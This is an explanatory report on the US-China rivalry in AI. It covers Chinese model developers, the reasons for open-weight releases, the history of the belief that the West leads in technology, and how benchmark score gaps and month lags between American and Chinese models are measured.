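# The US-China technology rivalry and how it shapes judgements of Chinese AI

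## The companies, the models and the terms

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governments, investors and customers want to know how the two countries' models compare, and Western commentators have long assumed that the United States and its allies lead in technology and that China follows. In July 2026, two news reports about the same Chinese model, published a week apart, gave readers opposite impressions of how Chinese and American models compare.

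Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released the model, Kimi K3, on 16 July. The next day, Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that America's commanding lead in advanced AI was gone. A week later, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% on a hacking test, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

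Axios relied mainly on Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one. Voters there preferred K3's front-end code (code for the part of a website that visitors see) to that of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less. Shen's figures came from two government bodies that test AI models, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers one skill, attacking computer systems. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

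Both sets of results can be right, since neither measured K3's overall ability. Votes on web pages are weak evidence for a headline about an erased national lead, and a hacking test is equally weak evidence that the model is well behind in general. Moonshot itself claimed less than Axios did. According to NDTV's *Kimi K3 vs OpenAI*, the company conceded in its launch notes that K3 trailed OpenAI's newest model and Fable 5 in overall performance.

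### The developers

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, finds the American field easy to describe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the lead. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, Anthropic makes the Claude models, which include the Fable and Opus lines, and Google makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, also build large models but trail those three.

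China's field is more crowded. Five developers matter most for comparisons with the United States:

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a side project at a hedge fund that trades by mathematical methods. By September 2026 it was preparing to sell shares in Shanghai, at a reported value of about $74 billion, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*.
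- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Other developers had built more than 100,000 variants of them by March 2026, the largest such family on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The count is from Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China.
- Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models.
- Z.ai makes the GLM models. It began as a spin-off of Tsinghua University in Beijing and also goes by the name Zhipu AI, as in Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may supply only with a licence.
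- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has its own family of models. Gul ranks its video generator, Seedance, among the most capable systems of its kind.

Dozens of other Chinese companies also train models, among them Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. Some are in businesses with no obvious connection to AI research. Xiaomi, which makes consumer products, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they carried nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, it was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter. Gul takes such cases as evidence that China's strength is spread over many firms, each of which may beat its American counterpart in a particular area. The OpenRouter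 figures support only part of that argument, because they measure use, and a cheap model can be widely used without being the most capable.

The spread complicates comparisons of the two countries, which usually set the best Chinese model against the best American one. The Chinese model under discussion in Washington was DeepSeek's in April 2026, Z.ai's in June and Moonshot's by late July.

### What the terms mean

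A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from patterns in a vast body of writing. Its parameters, also called weights, are numbers that determine how it responds to what a user types. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). That count is a poor guide to what the model costs to use, because K3 has a mixture-of-experts design, in which the parameters form 896 separate networks and only 16 of them work at a time.

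Training is the stage in which a developer adjusts a model's parameters until the model predicts well. For a leading model, this takes thousands of specialised chips and many millions of dollars. After training, the model runs each time somebody sends it a request, so the cost of running it grows with the number of requests.

Compute is the processing power that goes into either stage. Researchers often measure training compute in elementary arithmetic operations. Luong puts xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ operations and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a Chinese model of the same year, at 1.5 × 10²⁵, roughly one thirty-third as many. Developers can run short at both stages. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that when the Chinese company MiniMax presented its M4 model in December 2026, its founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model 50 points out of 100 and blamed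 limited computing power. Moonshot ran short after training. It stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed the machines it had for running the model, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer publishes, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and sells or gives access through its own website, app or programming interface. Journalists and companies often loosely call open-weight models "open source". A fully open-source model would also come with its code and training data, and Luong notes that most so-called open models come with only the weights. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) makes the same clarification.

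Whether a developer publishes a model's weights affects who controls the model after release. The developer of a closed model can screen requests on its own servers, change the model or withdraw it. UK AISI and CAISI had to test the American models with such safeguards switched off to see their full capabilities; the public versions have them on. A developer that has published the weights cannot recall the copies, and whoever runs a copy decides which safeguards to keep.

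A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. ExploitBench, the source of the 32.2% in Shen's report, is a benchmark that Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real security flaws in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets from a known flaw towards a working attack. Arena has no fixed tasks or correct answers. Its ratings depend on what visitors ask for and which reply they like, so they capture qualities that a benchmark misses, such as whether a web page looks good, but are little help in judging whether a model can carry out a long technical job.

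The frontier is the set of the most capable models that exist at a given date, and the public frontier includes only those that developers have released. Many writers, including Luong, define the frontier by what is available, which means the public frontier. The two can differ by a lot. On the day Axios called the American lead gone, it also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working on GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The frontier also moves quickly. Axios wrote that K3 had caught up with models that defined the frontier "just weeks ago", and in Arena's text ranking K3 passed Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had replaced as its flagship the month before.

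### Why most Chinese models are open and most American ones closed

Luong traces the American practice of keeping model weights private to scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute. Companies that believed in these laws spent heavily on ever larger training runs. They then differed partly in size and partly in things a rival could copy if it saw them: the mix of training data, the design of the computing clusters and the engineers' know-how. Firms guard all of this as trade secrets, and keeping the weights private helps them do so. Meta was the main exception, publishing the weights of its Llama models with some restrictions. Closed weights give only imperfect protection. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and other Chinese developers of distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones.

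Chinese developers had less to protect and more to gain from wide use. Free weights and low prices attract outside programmers, who adapt the models, find faults and build products on them. Luong argues that this leads to better models and still wider use. Chinese customers are also less willing than others to pay for software, so developers lose less income at home by opening their weights. The state has also sought since 2017 to spread AI through the whole economy, and the government's "AI+" initiative of August 2025 made adoption its organising principle. Open models serve that aim and reduce reliance on foreign technology.

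Access to compute also affects the decision to release open weights. American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, and a developer short of chips cannot serve everyone who wants its model. Luong leaves open whether China prefers openness or has made the best of a shortage. Moonshot's experience in July 2026 fits the second explanation well, because a company that is turning subscribers away loses little by letting others run its model for them. That explanation fits Alibaba less well, because Alibaba is one of China's large cloud providers and can earn money from open weights by renting out the machines people run them on. The reasons probably differ from company to company, so the phrase "China's open strategy" may make them sound more uniform than they are.

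Chinese state media are more generous. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) presents the models as advanced, affordable tools that help less developed nations bridge a global "intelligence gap". This fairly describes one effect, since a free model reaches users who could not pay for a closed one, but it is weak evidence of why a company with investors would give away its main product. Axios, in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), describes the same development as a commercial threat, in which Chinese firms take the market for cheap, customisable models and leave American firms with expensive niche products. Companies had begun moving to cheaper Chinese models before K3 came out.

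The pattern has exceptions on both sides, and a company may open one model and close the next.

### Timeline

A model can come out in stages, so it may have more than one release date. Moonshot offered K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. DeepSeek released V4 as a preview more than three months before it issued a finished version of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, on 31 July (Liu, 2026, *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*). Anyone counting the months between an American model and a Chinese one has to choose which date to use. The dates below are when each model first became available, except where the entry mentions weights.

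- July 2017: China's State Council, the country's cabinet, publishes a national AI plan with the goal of world leadership by 2030.
- October 2022: The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and tightens the rules in later years.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model that works through intermediate steps before it answers.
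- April 2026: DeepSeek releases V4 as a preview.
- June 2026: Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, which UK AISI found to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking tasks at the time of its tests.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.
- September 2026: DeepSeek releases V4.1-Flash.
- November 2026: Alibaba releases Qwen4-Max and Z.ai releases GLM-5.4, both listed in a monthly review of AI news, Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026).
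- November 2026: Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily calls the largest open model in the world.
- December 2026: MiniMax releases M4, and Yan announces that a stronger version will follow soon.

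## The belief that the West leads in technology

Axios could present an erased American lead as startling news because many readers took that lead for granted. The belief behind their reaction, the leadership assumption, is older than AI. It combines four claims:

- Western countries set the technological frontier.
- China advances by following them, adopting and improving what others have invented.
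- The cause lies in institutions. Free inquiry, competitive markets and open universities produce inventions, and China's political system restricts them.
- The order will therefore last as long as that system does.

A person can accept the first claim without the others. An investor might think that American companies build the best AI models because they have more money and better chips. That view implies nothing about free speech and gives no reason to expect the lead to last once Chinese companies have enough chips. Someone else might agree that China has advanced by following and still expect it to take the lead, as the United States once overtook Britain. The claims also need different evidence, since a comparison of two new models is relevant only to the first.

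In AI, "the West leads" means in practice that the United States leads.

### How technology became a measure of peoples

In *Machines as the Measure of Men* (1989), the historian Michael Adas studied five centuries of European writing about Africa, India and China to find out when and why Europeans came to think they were ahead. Early travellers judged other peoples largely by religion and custom. In a 2013 interview for Empire Studies, Adas said that until well into the eighteenth century Europeans were often in awe of Asia's great cities and productive farms. Industry then became a new standard for comparison. When railways reached India in the 1850s, many European observers took them as a sign of moral as well as material superiority.

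The West was materially superior by then, but that did not justify the moral conclusion. Adas argues that the West's advances also led people to undervalue others' contributions, such as China's invention of guns. He finds the same confidence in modernisation theory, the Cold War doctrine that poorer countries would develop by adopting Western methods.

Joseph Needham, a British biochemist who turned to the history of Chinese science, wanted to know why Europe had pulled ahead. In a May 1948 book proposal, quoted in The New Atlantis' *In Search of Chinese Science*, he asked which "inhibiting factors" had prevented the rise of modern science in Asia. Needham's *Science and Society in East and West*, a 1964 essay that he later revised, also asks why China had been much better than Europe at gaining and applying knowledge of nature for the first fourteen centuries AD and several before them.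 The wheelbarrow, for instance, was common in China by the third century, long before Europeans had it.

Needham looked to society for both answers. Europe's many seas encouraged trade, and merchant capitalism developed there alongside modern science. China's farmers needed flood control, irrigation and canals, and a central state ran these works through officials who did not inherit their posts. Needham thought this bureaucracy explained why modern science did not arise in China unaided. He flatly rejected any explanation based on a deficiency of "the Chinese mind". His work therefore supports the claim that institutions matter, but it counts against the claim that the West will stay ahead, because by his account China had previously led for well over a thousand years. *The Needham Puzzle Reconsidered* (Augier, Guo and Rowen, 2016) examines how China's history, culture and institutions help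 or hinder innovation now.

### Rich countries invent and others produce

In *International Investment and International Trade in the Product Cycle* (1966), the economist Raymond Vernon explained American leadership by market conditions, without reference to political freedom. He assumed that firms in all advanced countries have equal access to scientific knowledge but differ in the opportunities they notice. Average incomes in the United States were then twice those of Western Europe, and labour was expensive, so American entrepreneurs were the first to see a market for products that suited high incomes or saved labour, such as the home washing machine and the fork-lift truck.

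The design of a new product keeps changing at first, and its maker needs to be close to customers and suppliers. Production therefore starts in the United States even if costs are lower elsewhere. As the design settles and demand grows in other rich countries, firms open factories there, which may eventually export to the United States. Once the product is fully standardised and sells mainly on price, poorer countries with cheap labour can compete. Vernon's examples of such goods included plain textiles, crude steel and simple fertilisers.

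Vernon's product cycle theory resembles the popular idea that the West invents and China manufactures, but it does not imply a permanent order. If high incomes and expensive labour prompt invention, any country that acquires them should start to invent. Vernon also limited the theory to products that suit high incomes or save labour, and noted that Germany may have excelled in plastics because it lacked raw materials. In *The Product Cycle Hypothesis in a New International Environment* (1979), he wrote that the theory had lost much of its force because inventive companies now had subsidiaries in many countries and the advanced countries' own markets had changed.

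### "Why China Can't Innovate"

In 2014 the Harvard Business Review published "Why China Can't Innovate", by the business-school scholars Regina Abrami, William Kirby and Warren McFarlan. Asia Times' *Why the Americans are unlikely to outpace Chinese innovations* places it in a run of sceptical articles going back to 2010. People still cite the Harvard article for its title. In early 2025, Coda Story named it as an example of how American media had built an image of "insurmountable Western technological superiority".

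The article's argument was narrower than that. Brookings' *The Ties that Bind* summarises it as a prediction that Chinese innovation would wane because Beijing controls the universities too tightly, which leaves "too many decisions to too few, too self-important, people". This is a criticism of how China governs its universities, and the prediction implies that China already had some innovation to lose.

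The Brookings commentary extends the criticism to engineers' professional societies, where Communist Party members hold 30 to 40% of board seats. Its author saw such members end rambling discussions by remarking that the Party would not be interested. A Western board would have let the discussion continue in case something useful came of it. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is anecdotal. The book that Abrami, Kirby and McFarlan published in the same year has a similar weakness. *Can China Lead in Innovation?* (2014), an admiring review, concedes that the book is "not heavy on data".

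Other writers of the time also blamed China's system rather than its people. Wadhwa (2013) made this distinction in his title, *Chinese Can Innovate–But China Can’t*. The Diplomat's *Why China Can’t Innovate* (2014) acknowledged that China had sharply increased its research spending, but argued that its system discouraged innovation in practice. But Tom Standage of The Economist told Mahajan and Tian (2013) that China's ability to innovate was "massively underrated, particularly in America".

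Gordon (2025), in *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley's AI lead*, gives two versions of the saying people used to sum up this argument: the United States innovates and China iterates, or, less politely, China imitates. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, agreed that the basic inventions in AI were American. But he expected the next stage to depend on applying them, where China's data, engineers and fiercely competitive start-ups would give it an advantage.

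Whether China applies technology unusually well is still in dispute. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has argued that China is comparatively weak at spreading new technology through its economy. The World Economic Forum's *Why China’s AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise*, an opinion article by a former employee of the Chinese technology company Baidu, objects that Ding used a narrow measure, the number of institutions with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. It cites China's rapid adoption of mobile payments, high-speed rail and industrial robots as counterevidence. The objection is fair, since conference papers are weak evidence of whether factories use AI, but success with mobile payments does not guarantee success with language models. Lee's division of labour also fits poorly with DeepSeek's R1, which drew attention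 as a piece of model-building.

### The institutional argument, premise by premise

Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, sets out the reasoning behind the institutional claim in Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025), before arguing against it. It has four premises:

1. Innovation needs heavy investment. Autocrats spend on themselves and their supporters, and they frighten investors by seizing funds and interfering with the currency.
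2. Innovation needs a skilled workforce. In autocracies, corrupt officials steal the money meant for education and research.
3. Innovation needs people who can organise and exchange information freely. Autocrats suppress both in order to stay in power.
4. An autocrat who relaxes control enough to solve these problems risks losing power. The political scientist Samuel Huntington called this choice the king's dilemma.

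Lind said in Dartmouth's *Smart Authoritarianism* (2025) that the scholarly consensus was that autocracies can reach middle income by mobilising labour and capital, but then stall unless they liberalise. Scholars expected China to stall too, according to Lind.

The first two premises describe badly run autocracies, since one-party rule doesn't make theft from the research budget inevitable. The third and fourth apply to any autocracy, so the argument depends on them. If a government can let engineers exchange ideas freely while stopping citizens from organising against it, the dilemma is much less severe than Huntington supposed.

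### Innovation without political freedom

Lind argues that China has done this. She calls its method "smart authoritarianism", a mixture of firm political control and selective economic openness that China learned partly from Singapore. The government kept the economy stable enough to attract foreign investors, who brought technology with them, and it spent heavily on universities and research. It let scientists, students and business people travel and join international networks. Private companies, universities and media flourished under Party supervision. Censors often made unwelcome material slow to reach or buried it under other content rather than banning it outright.

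*How China achieved innovation without freedom* (Lind, 2025) offers several results as evidence of Chinese innovation. China has more than 80% of the world's solar manufacturing capacity. The Chinese company DJI has more than 70% of the world market for commercial drones. China overtook Japan as the largest car exporter in 2023, and it ranks tenth in the Global Innovation Index, ahead of Japan, Germany and France.

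Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. Solar panels are a standardised product that sells largely on price, so Vernon's theory predicts that they will be made in a lower-cost country, whoever invented them. The theory explains drones and electric cars less well, because Chinese companies took the lead while the designs were still changing. New medicines are stronger evidence still, because a first-in-class drug works in a way that no existing drug does, so a company cannot develop one by following others. At a Stanford conference in spring 2026, the physician and scientist Chenjian Li said that Chinese start-ups were moving into first-in-class drugs and that Pfizer, Merck and Eli Lilly were paying billions for Chinese medicines.

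*China's Innovative Capacity Is Underestimated*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that other speakers at the conference were less impressed. Scott Kennedy, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, described China's record as "bumpy success". He used the phrase "an American plane with Chinese paint" for the outcome in commercial aviation, which has received more state investment than any other sector.

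Autocracies can therefore innovate, but this does not refute the weaker claim that political control reduces innovation, which Lind accepts. In *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), she said that China's leaders knowingly give up some growth and innovation to keep control, and that China was still a middle-income country. The old prediction that autocracies stall at that level may therefore still prove right for China, even though China reached the frontier in several industries, contrary to the theory.

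Sceptics of Lind's theory point to the government's crackdown on technology companies, which began in 2020 and destroyed a great deal of wealth. Lind replies that the government has eased up since 2023 and that smart authoritarianism allows for both tightening and loosening. Because her theory fits both, it is hard to test. It would be easier to test if it predicted how much repression it takes to reduce an industry's innovation.

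Some scholars still hold the older view. *The World's Innovation Fire-Breathing Dragon* (2024), by the Washington think tank ITIF, quotes the China scholar George Magnus, who wrote in May 2024 that China could not create a true climate of innovation while its politics remained rigid. ITIF answers that people once made similar arguments about South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. But South Korea and Taiwan became democracies in the late 1980s and 1990s, on the way to the technological frontier, so their success could also support Magnus's argument. Singapore is a better counterexample, though it is a single city with fewer people than many Chinese provincial capitals.

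### Did Chinese AI research follow?

*A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2019) directly tests the claim that China follows in AI. It uses a database of English-language papers, searched for 64 AI terms, from the 1960s for the United States and from 1981 for China. For each term, it measures how many years China's annual output took to match what the United States had published in a given year. For example, American institutions published 75 papers on neural networks in 1987, and Chinese institutions passed that number in 1993, a delay of six years. The average delay across all terms shrank by about 0.6 years annually and disappeared around mid-2011.

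Volume might hide a difference in what researchers worked on, so Ish and colleagues also compared topics. They calculated each term's share of a country's papers in a given year, then took half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

Δ = ½ Σ |share in China − share in the United States|

The result is 0 if the two countries divide their work identically and 1 if they have no topic in common. The measure can also compare different years, such as China in 2005 with America in 1995. Until about 2010, China's mix of topics tended to be more like America's from earlier years than America's from the same year. After that, the two countries' mixes became much more similar.

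This supports the idea that Chinese research once followed American research, and it places the end of that pattern around 2010, before the Harvard Business Review article appeared. Neural networks became popular in both countries around 1990. American researchers moved on to other methods around the turn of the century, while Chinese researchers stayed with neural networks longer. Chinese research therefore looked dated partly because it kept using the method that today's language models are based on, which makes the finding less flattering to the United States than it first seems.

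Ish and colleagues say that trailing in topics did not necessarily make Chinese research less effective. They also warn that their data leave out work in Chinese. A search for "machine learning" found 4,365 papers from China in their database, while a search for the Chinese term in a Chinese database found 10,733. They did not count citations, so their figures cannot show which country's papers contained the most important ideas.

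### Who made the first inventions in AI

People who believe the West leads can reply that originality matters more than volume, and that most of the first inventions in AI came from the West. The main events of the past decade support this view. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and the reasoning model o1 in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 a few months later. At the Stanford conference in 2026, speakers cited Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of the United States reaching a frontier capability first. Keyu Jin, an economist whom Gordon quotes, also contrasts American "breakthrough, systemwide thinking" with a Chinese focus on solving particular problems.

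The reply is weaker because it is not always clear what makes an invention Western. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing developed residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. The transformer later used the same technique. The researchers worked for an American company, but they worked in China and had studied there, so the invention is Western if classified by company and Chinese if classified by place. The institutional claim does not settle the matter, because an American company's laboratory in Beijing operates partly under each country's institutions. Chinese companies have also made technical inventions since then, so the reply is correct only if it is qualified with "mostly".

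Even if every advance had come first from the United States, that would not show that free institutions were the cause. The United States also had more capital and more chips, and it had long attracted foreign researchers. The history of inventions alone is not enough to separate these causes. The reply supports the claim that the frontier has been Western, and much of the claim that China has followed, but it offers little support for the claim that this order will last. Sceptics who once doubted that China could innovate have also retreated to arguing about who invented things first.

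### Evidence and prejudice

Some critics think the assumption that the West leads in technology rests on prejudice as well as evidence. After DeepSeek released R1, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in a Bloomberg column that xenophobia underlies American "tech exceptionalism" and that there is an "entrenched bias" that China just copies. She also attributed the surprise at R1 to the language barrier, separate social media, a shrinking number of foreign reporters in China, and Chinese founders who avoid publicity. These factors can explain why few Americans had heard of DeepSeek, but not why some people dismissed it as a copycat once they had.

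The evidence for prejudice also needs careful reading. Coda Story quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying in India that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us". He was talking about teams with limited resources, so the remark reflects his faith in money more than his view of Chinese engineers. Chinese writers have also made the sceptics' complaint. ChinaFile's *‘Why Do Chinese Lack Creativity?’* includes a Chinese commentator's criticism of shortcuts in science, which cites a much-praised computer chip of 2003 that turned out to be a fraud. Sceptics therefore had real failures to point to, although people can also absorb a prejudice against their own country.

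Adas, who knew the older European writings well, treated technology as their main theme and racism as a secondary one. But in his 2013 interview he called Western notions of superiority "often racialized", and he recalled that Japan's industrial success left racist thinkers unsure where to place the Japanese. Theodore Roosevelt mused that they might best be seen as "white" Asians, so although evidence had changed his opinion of Japan, he still expressed it in terms of the old racial ranking.

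One way to separate the two explanations is to look at which countries are doubted. Doubts about institutions should apply to all autocracies and not to democracies, so they do not easily explain a remark that Hendrix heard about from Lind. In the 1950s John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, told the Japanese, whose country was by then a democracy, that they could never produce anything Americans would want to buy. Lind's explanation is that observers see how far a poorer country's goods are from the best in the world and cannot imagine the gap closing. Prejudice would also explain the remark, so it helps to look at cases where race played little part. In one such case, Britain began in 1887 to require marks of origin on many foreign goods, largely because of complaints about cheap German imitations. This suggests that leading countries tend to look down on newcomers whatever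 their race, though it does not rule out an additional prejudice against Asian ones.

Prejudice against Chinese ability should lead people to underestimate China, but Lind also remembers people who were sure, for equally poor reasons, that China would dominate the world. Errors in both directions suggest that ignorance is at least partly to blame. People also differ in how they respond to being wrong. Ding told Gordon that "a lot of us, including myself, got this wrong", while Lind complains that many others forget they ever doubted China.

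The most direct way to test whether this belief affects judgements of Chinese AI is to change the label on the same answer. If people rate the answer lower when they believe a Chinese model wrote it, its content cannot be the reason. The cause could still be distrust of the Chinese government rather than a low opinion of Chinese engineers, so an experimenter would have to ask about the answer's quality separately from whether people would use the model.

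## What it means to be months behind

Researchers can test the first part of the leadership assumption, that Western countries set the technological frontier, by measuring models. In spring 2026, three groups published measurements that seem to disagree. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, all of them Chinese at the time, were on average four months behind the best closed ones. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's two V4 models, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier.

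Headlines varied with the study they covered. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) covered the Stanford figure in April. After CAISI published its result in May, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* gave the opposite impression. Stanford and CAISI measured the gap differently, which explains most of the disagreement.

### Score gap and lag

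A score gap is the difference between two models' results on the same test at the same date, in points. A lag is the time between an American model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it, in months. The speed of the frontier connects them:

lag ≈ score gap ÷ points the frontier gains per month

The same score gap means a longer lag when progress is slower. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An 8-point gap is a lag of about 7 months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one.

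A lag also describes the past. If a Chinese model released today matches an American model from eight months ago, China will not necessarily match today's best American model in eight months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people who run the coding benchmark WeirdML, gives an example. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same score levels 4.3 months later. That gap measures both how long OpenAI's September 2024 lead lasted and how old the lead was when DeepSeek closed it in January 2025. Today, researchers can measure the age of a lead that has just been closed, but not how long the newest models will stay ahead, because nobody has caught up with them yet.

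### Arena scores and the 2.7%

Stanford HAI took its figure from Arena. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score there, 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The site works out the scores that best fit all its visitors' votes, much as chess federations rate players from their games. If d is the difference between two models' scores, the higher-rated model's expected share of the votes is:

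share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a difference of 39 points, this gives 0.556, so Claude should win about 56 of every 100 votes against Dola-Seed, not counting ties.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so Arena could add 1,000 to every score without changing a single prediction. But Stanford HAI's 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464, would fall to 1.6%, or 39 divided by 2,464. If Arena instead subtracted 1,000 from every score, the same lead would become 8.4%. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so the percentage is not a share of anything. Stanford HAI also gives two percentages for the best closed model's 49-point lead over the best open one, 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another. Dividing by the higher score gives the first, and dividing by the lower score gives the second.

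The figure spread anyway, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. But the earlier figures came from benchmarks, where a percentage point is one more correct answer in every hundred, so they can't be compared with the 2.7%, which is based on Arena scores. Fortune (2026) made a better comparison by using Arena scores for both dates. In May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. A 300-point lead means winning 85% of the votes, so the fall to 56% is a large and real change.

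Comparing other percentages raises the same problem. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, apparently on LiveBench, a set of tests with right and wrong answers. This doesn't mean the gap had more than doubled since March. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. A percentage makes more sense on a test marked from 0 to 100, where zero means no correct answers, but it still depends on how difficult the questions are.

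A figure of 56% is close to parity as a measure of what Arena's visitors prefer. But many everyday requests are easy enough for both models to answer well, and votes on those requests are weak evidence of which model could do harder work. Stanford HAI also cites research by Singh and colleagues, who argue that companies can try out variants of a model on Arena without publishing the results, and that training on Arena-style data improves a model's performance on tests derived from the site. A high Arena score may therefore partly reflect practice at this kind of test.

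### How Epoch counts the months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Its scale is also arbitrary: Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. To measure the lag between the United States and China, Epoch AI repeats the same steps for each day:

1. Find the Chinese model with the highest score so far.
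2. Look back for the last day on which the leading American model had the same score or a lower one. Scores within one point count as the same.
3. Count the time since then.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, is a good test of the rule, although it was not the highest-scoring Chinese model at the time. It has 149.24 points in Epoch's data from 1 September 2026. GPT-5 has 150.00, which is within a point and so counts as equal. GPT-5 Pro, which took the lead on 7 October 2025, has 150.29, just over a point ahead of V4 Pro. The lag therefore runs from 7 October to 24 April, about six and a half months.

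Small changes to the scores or the method would change this estimate. If GPT-5 Pro had scored a tenth of a point lower, V4 Pro would have counted as equal to it too. The lag would then have been about five months, measured from the next American advance, Google's Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November. Without the one-point tolerance, V4 Pro would not have caught up even with GPT-5, and the lag would have been eight and a half months.

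The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for V4 Pro runs from 147.5 to 151.2. If the frontier gains 14 points a year, that range covers a little over three months of progress. Epoch also recalculates every score when new results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, had 159.4 points in the data behind Epoch's comparison of open and closed models and 161.7 in the September data. Comparing a Chinese model's score from one version of the index with an American model's from another can easily add or remove two months of lag.

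### Why 8 points came out as four months

Epoch reports an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months between open and closed models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap should equal a lag of nearly seven months. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The explanation is that Epoch defines catching up generously. It draws random samples from its full set of benchmark results, recalculates all the scores for each sample, and counts an open model as having plausibly caught up if it beats an earlier leader in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six. The remaining difference from seven months is unsurprising because the frontier advances in jumps, and 14 points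 a year is only its average speed.

The 5% rule is reasonable for finding the shortest lag that the data allow, but the result is too low as a best estimate, because failing to show that one model is better doesn't show that the two are equal. The rule also makes it easier for a model to count as having caught up if it has taken fewer tests, because its score is less certain. Six months is therefore the better summary of Epoch's data, and "at least four" is a fair description of the published figure.

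### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI borrowed its method from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory estimates students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from a table of who answered what correctly. CAISI treated models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The probability p that a model solves a task is:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

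Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. The formula implies that the odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference in their abilities.

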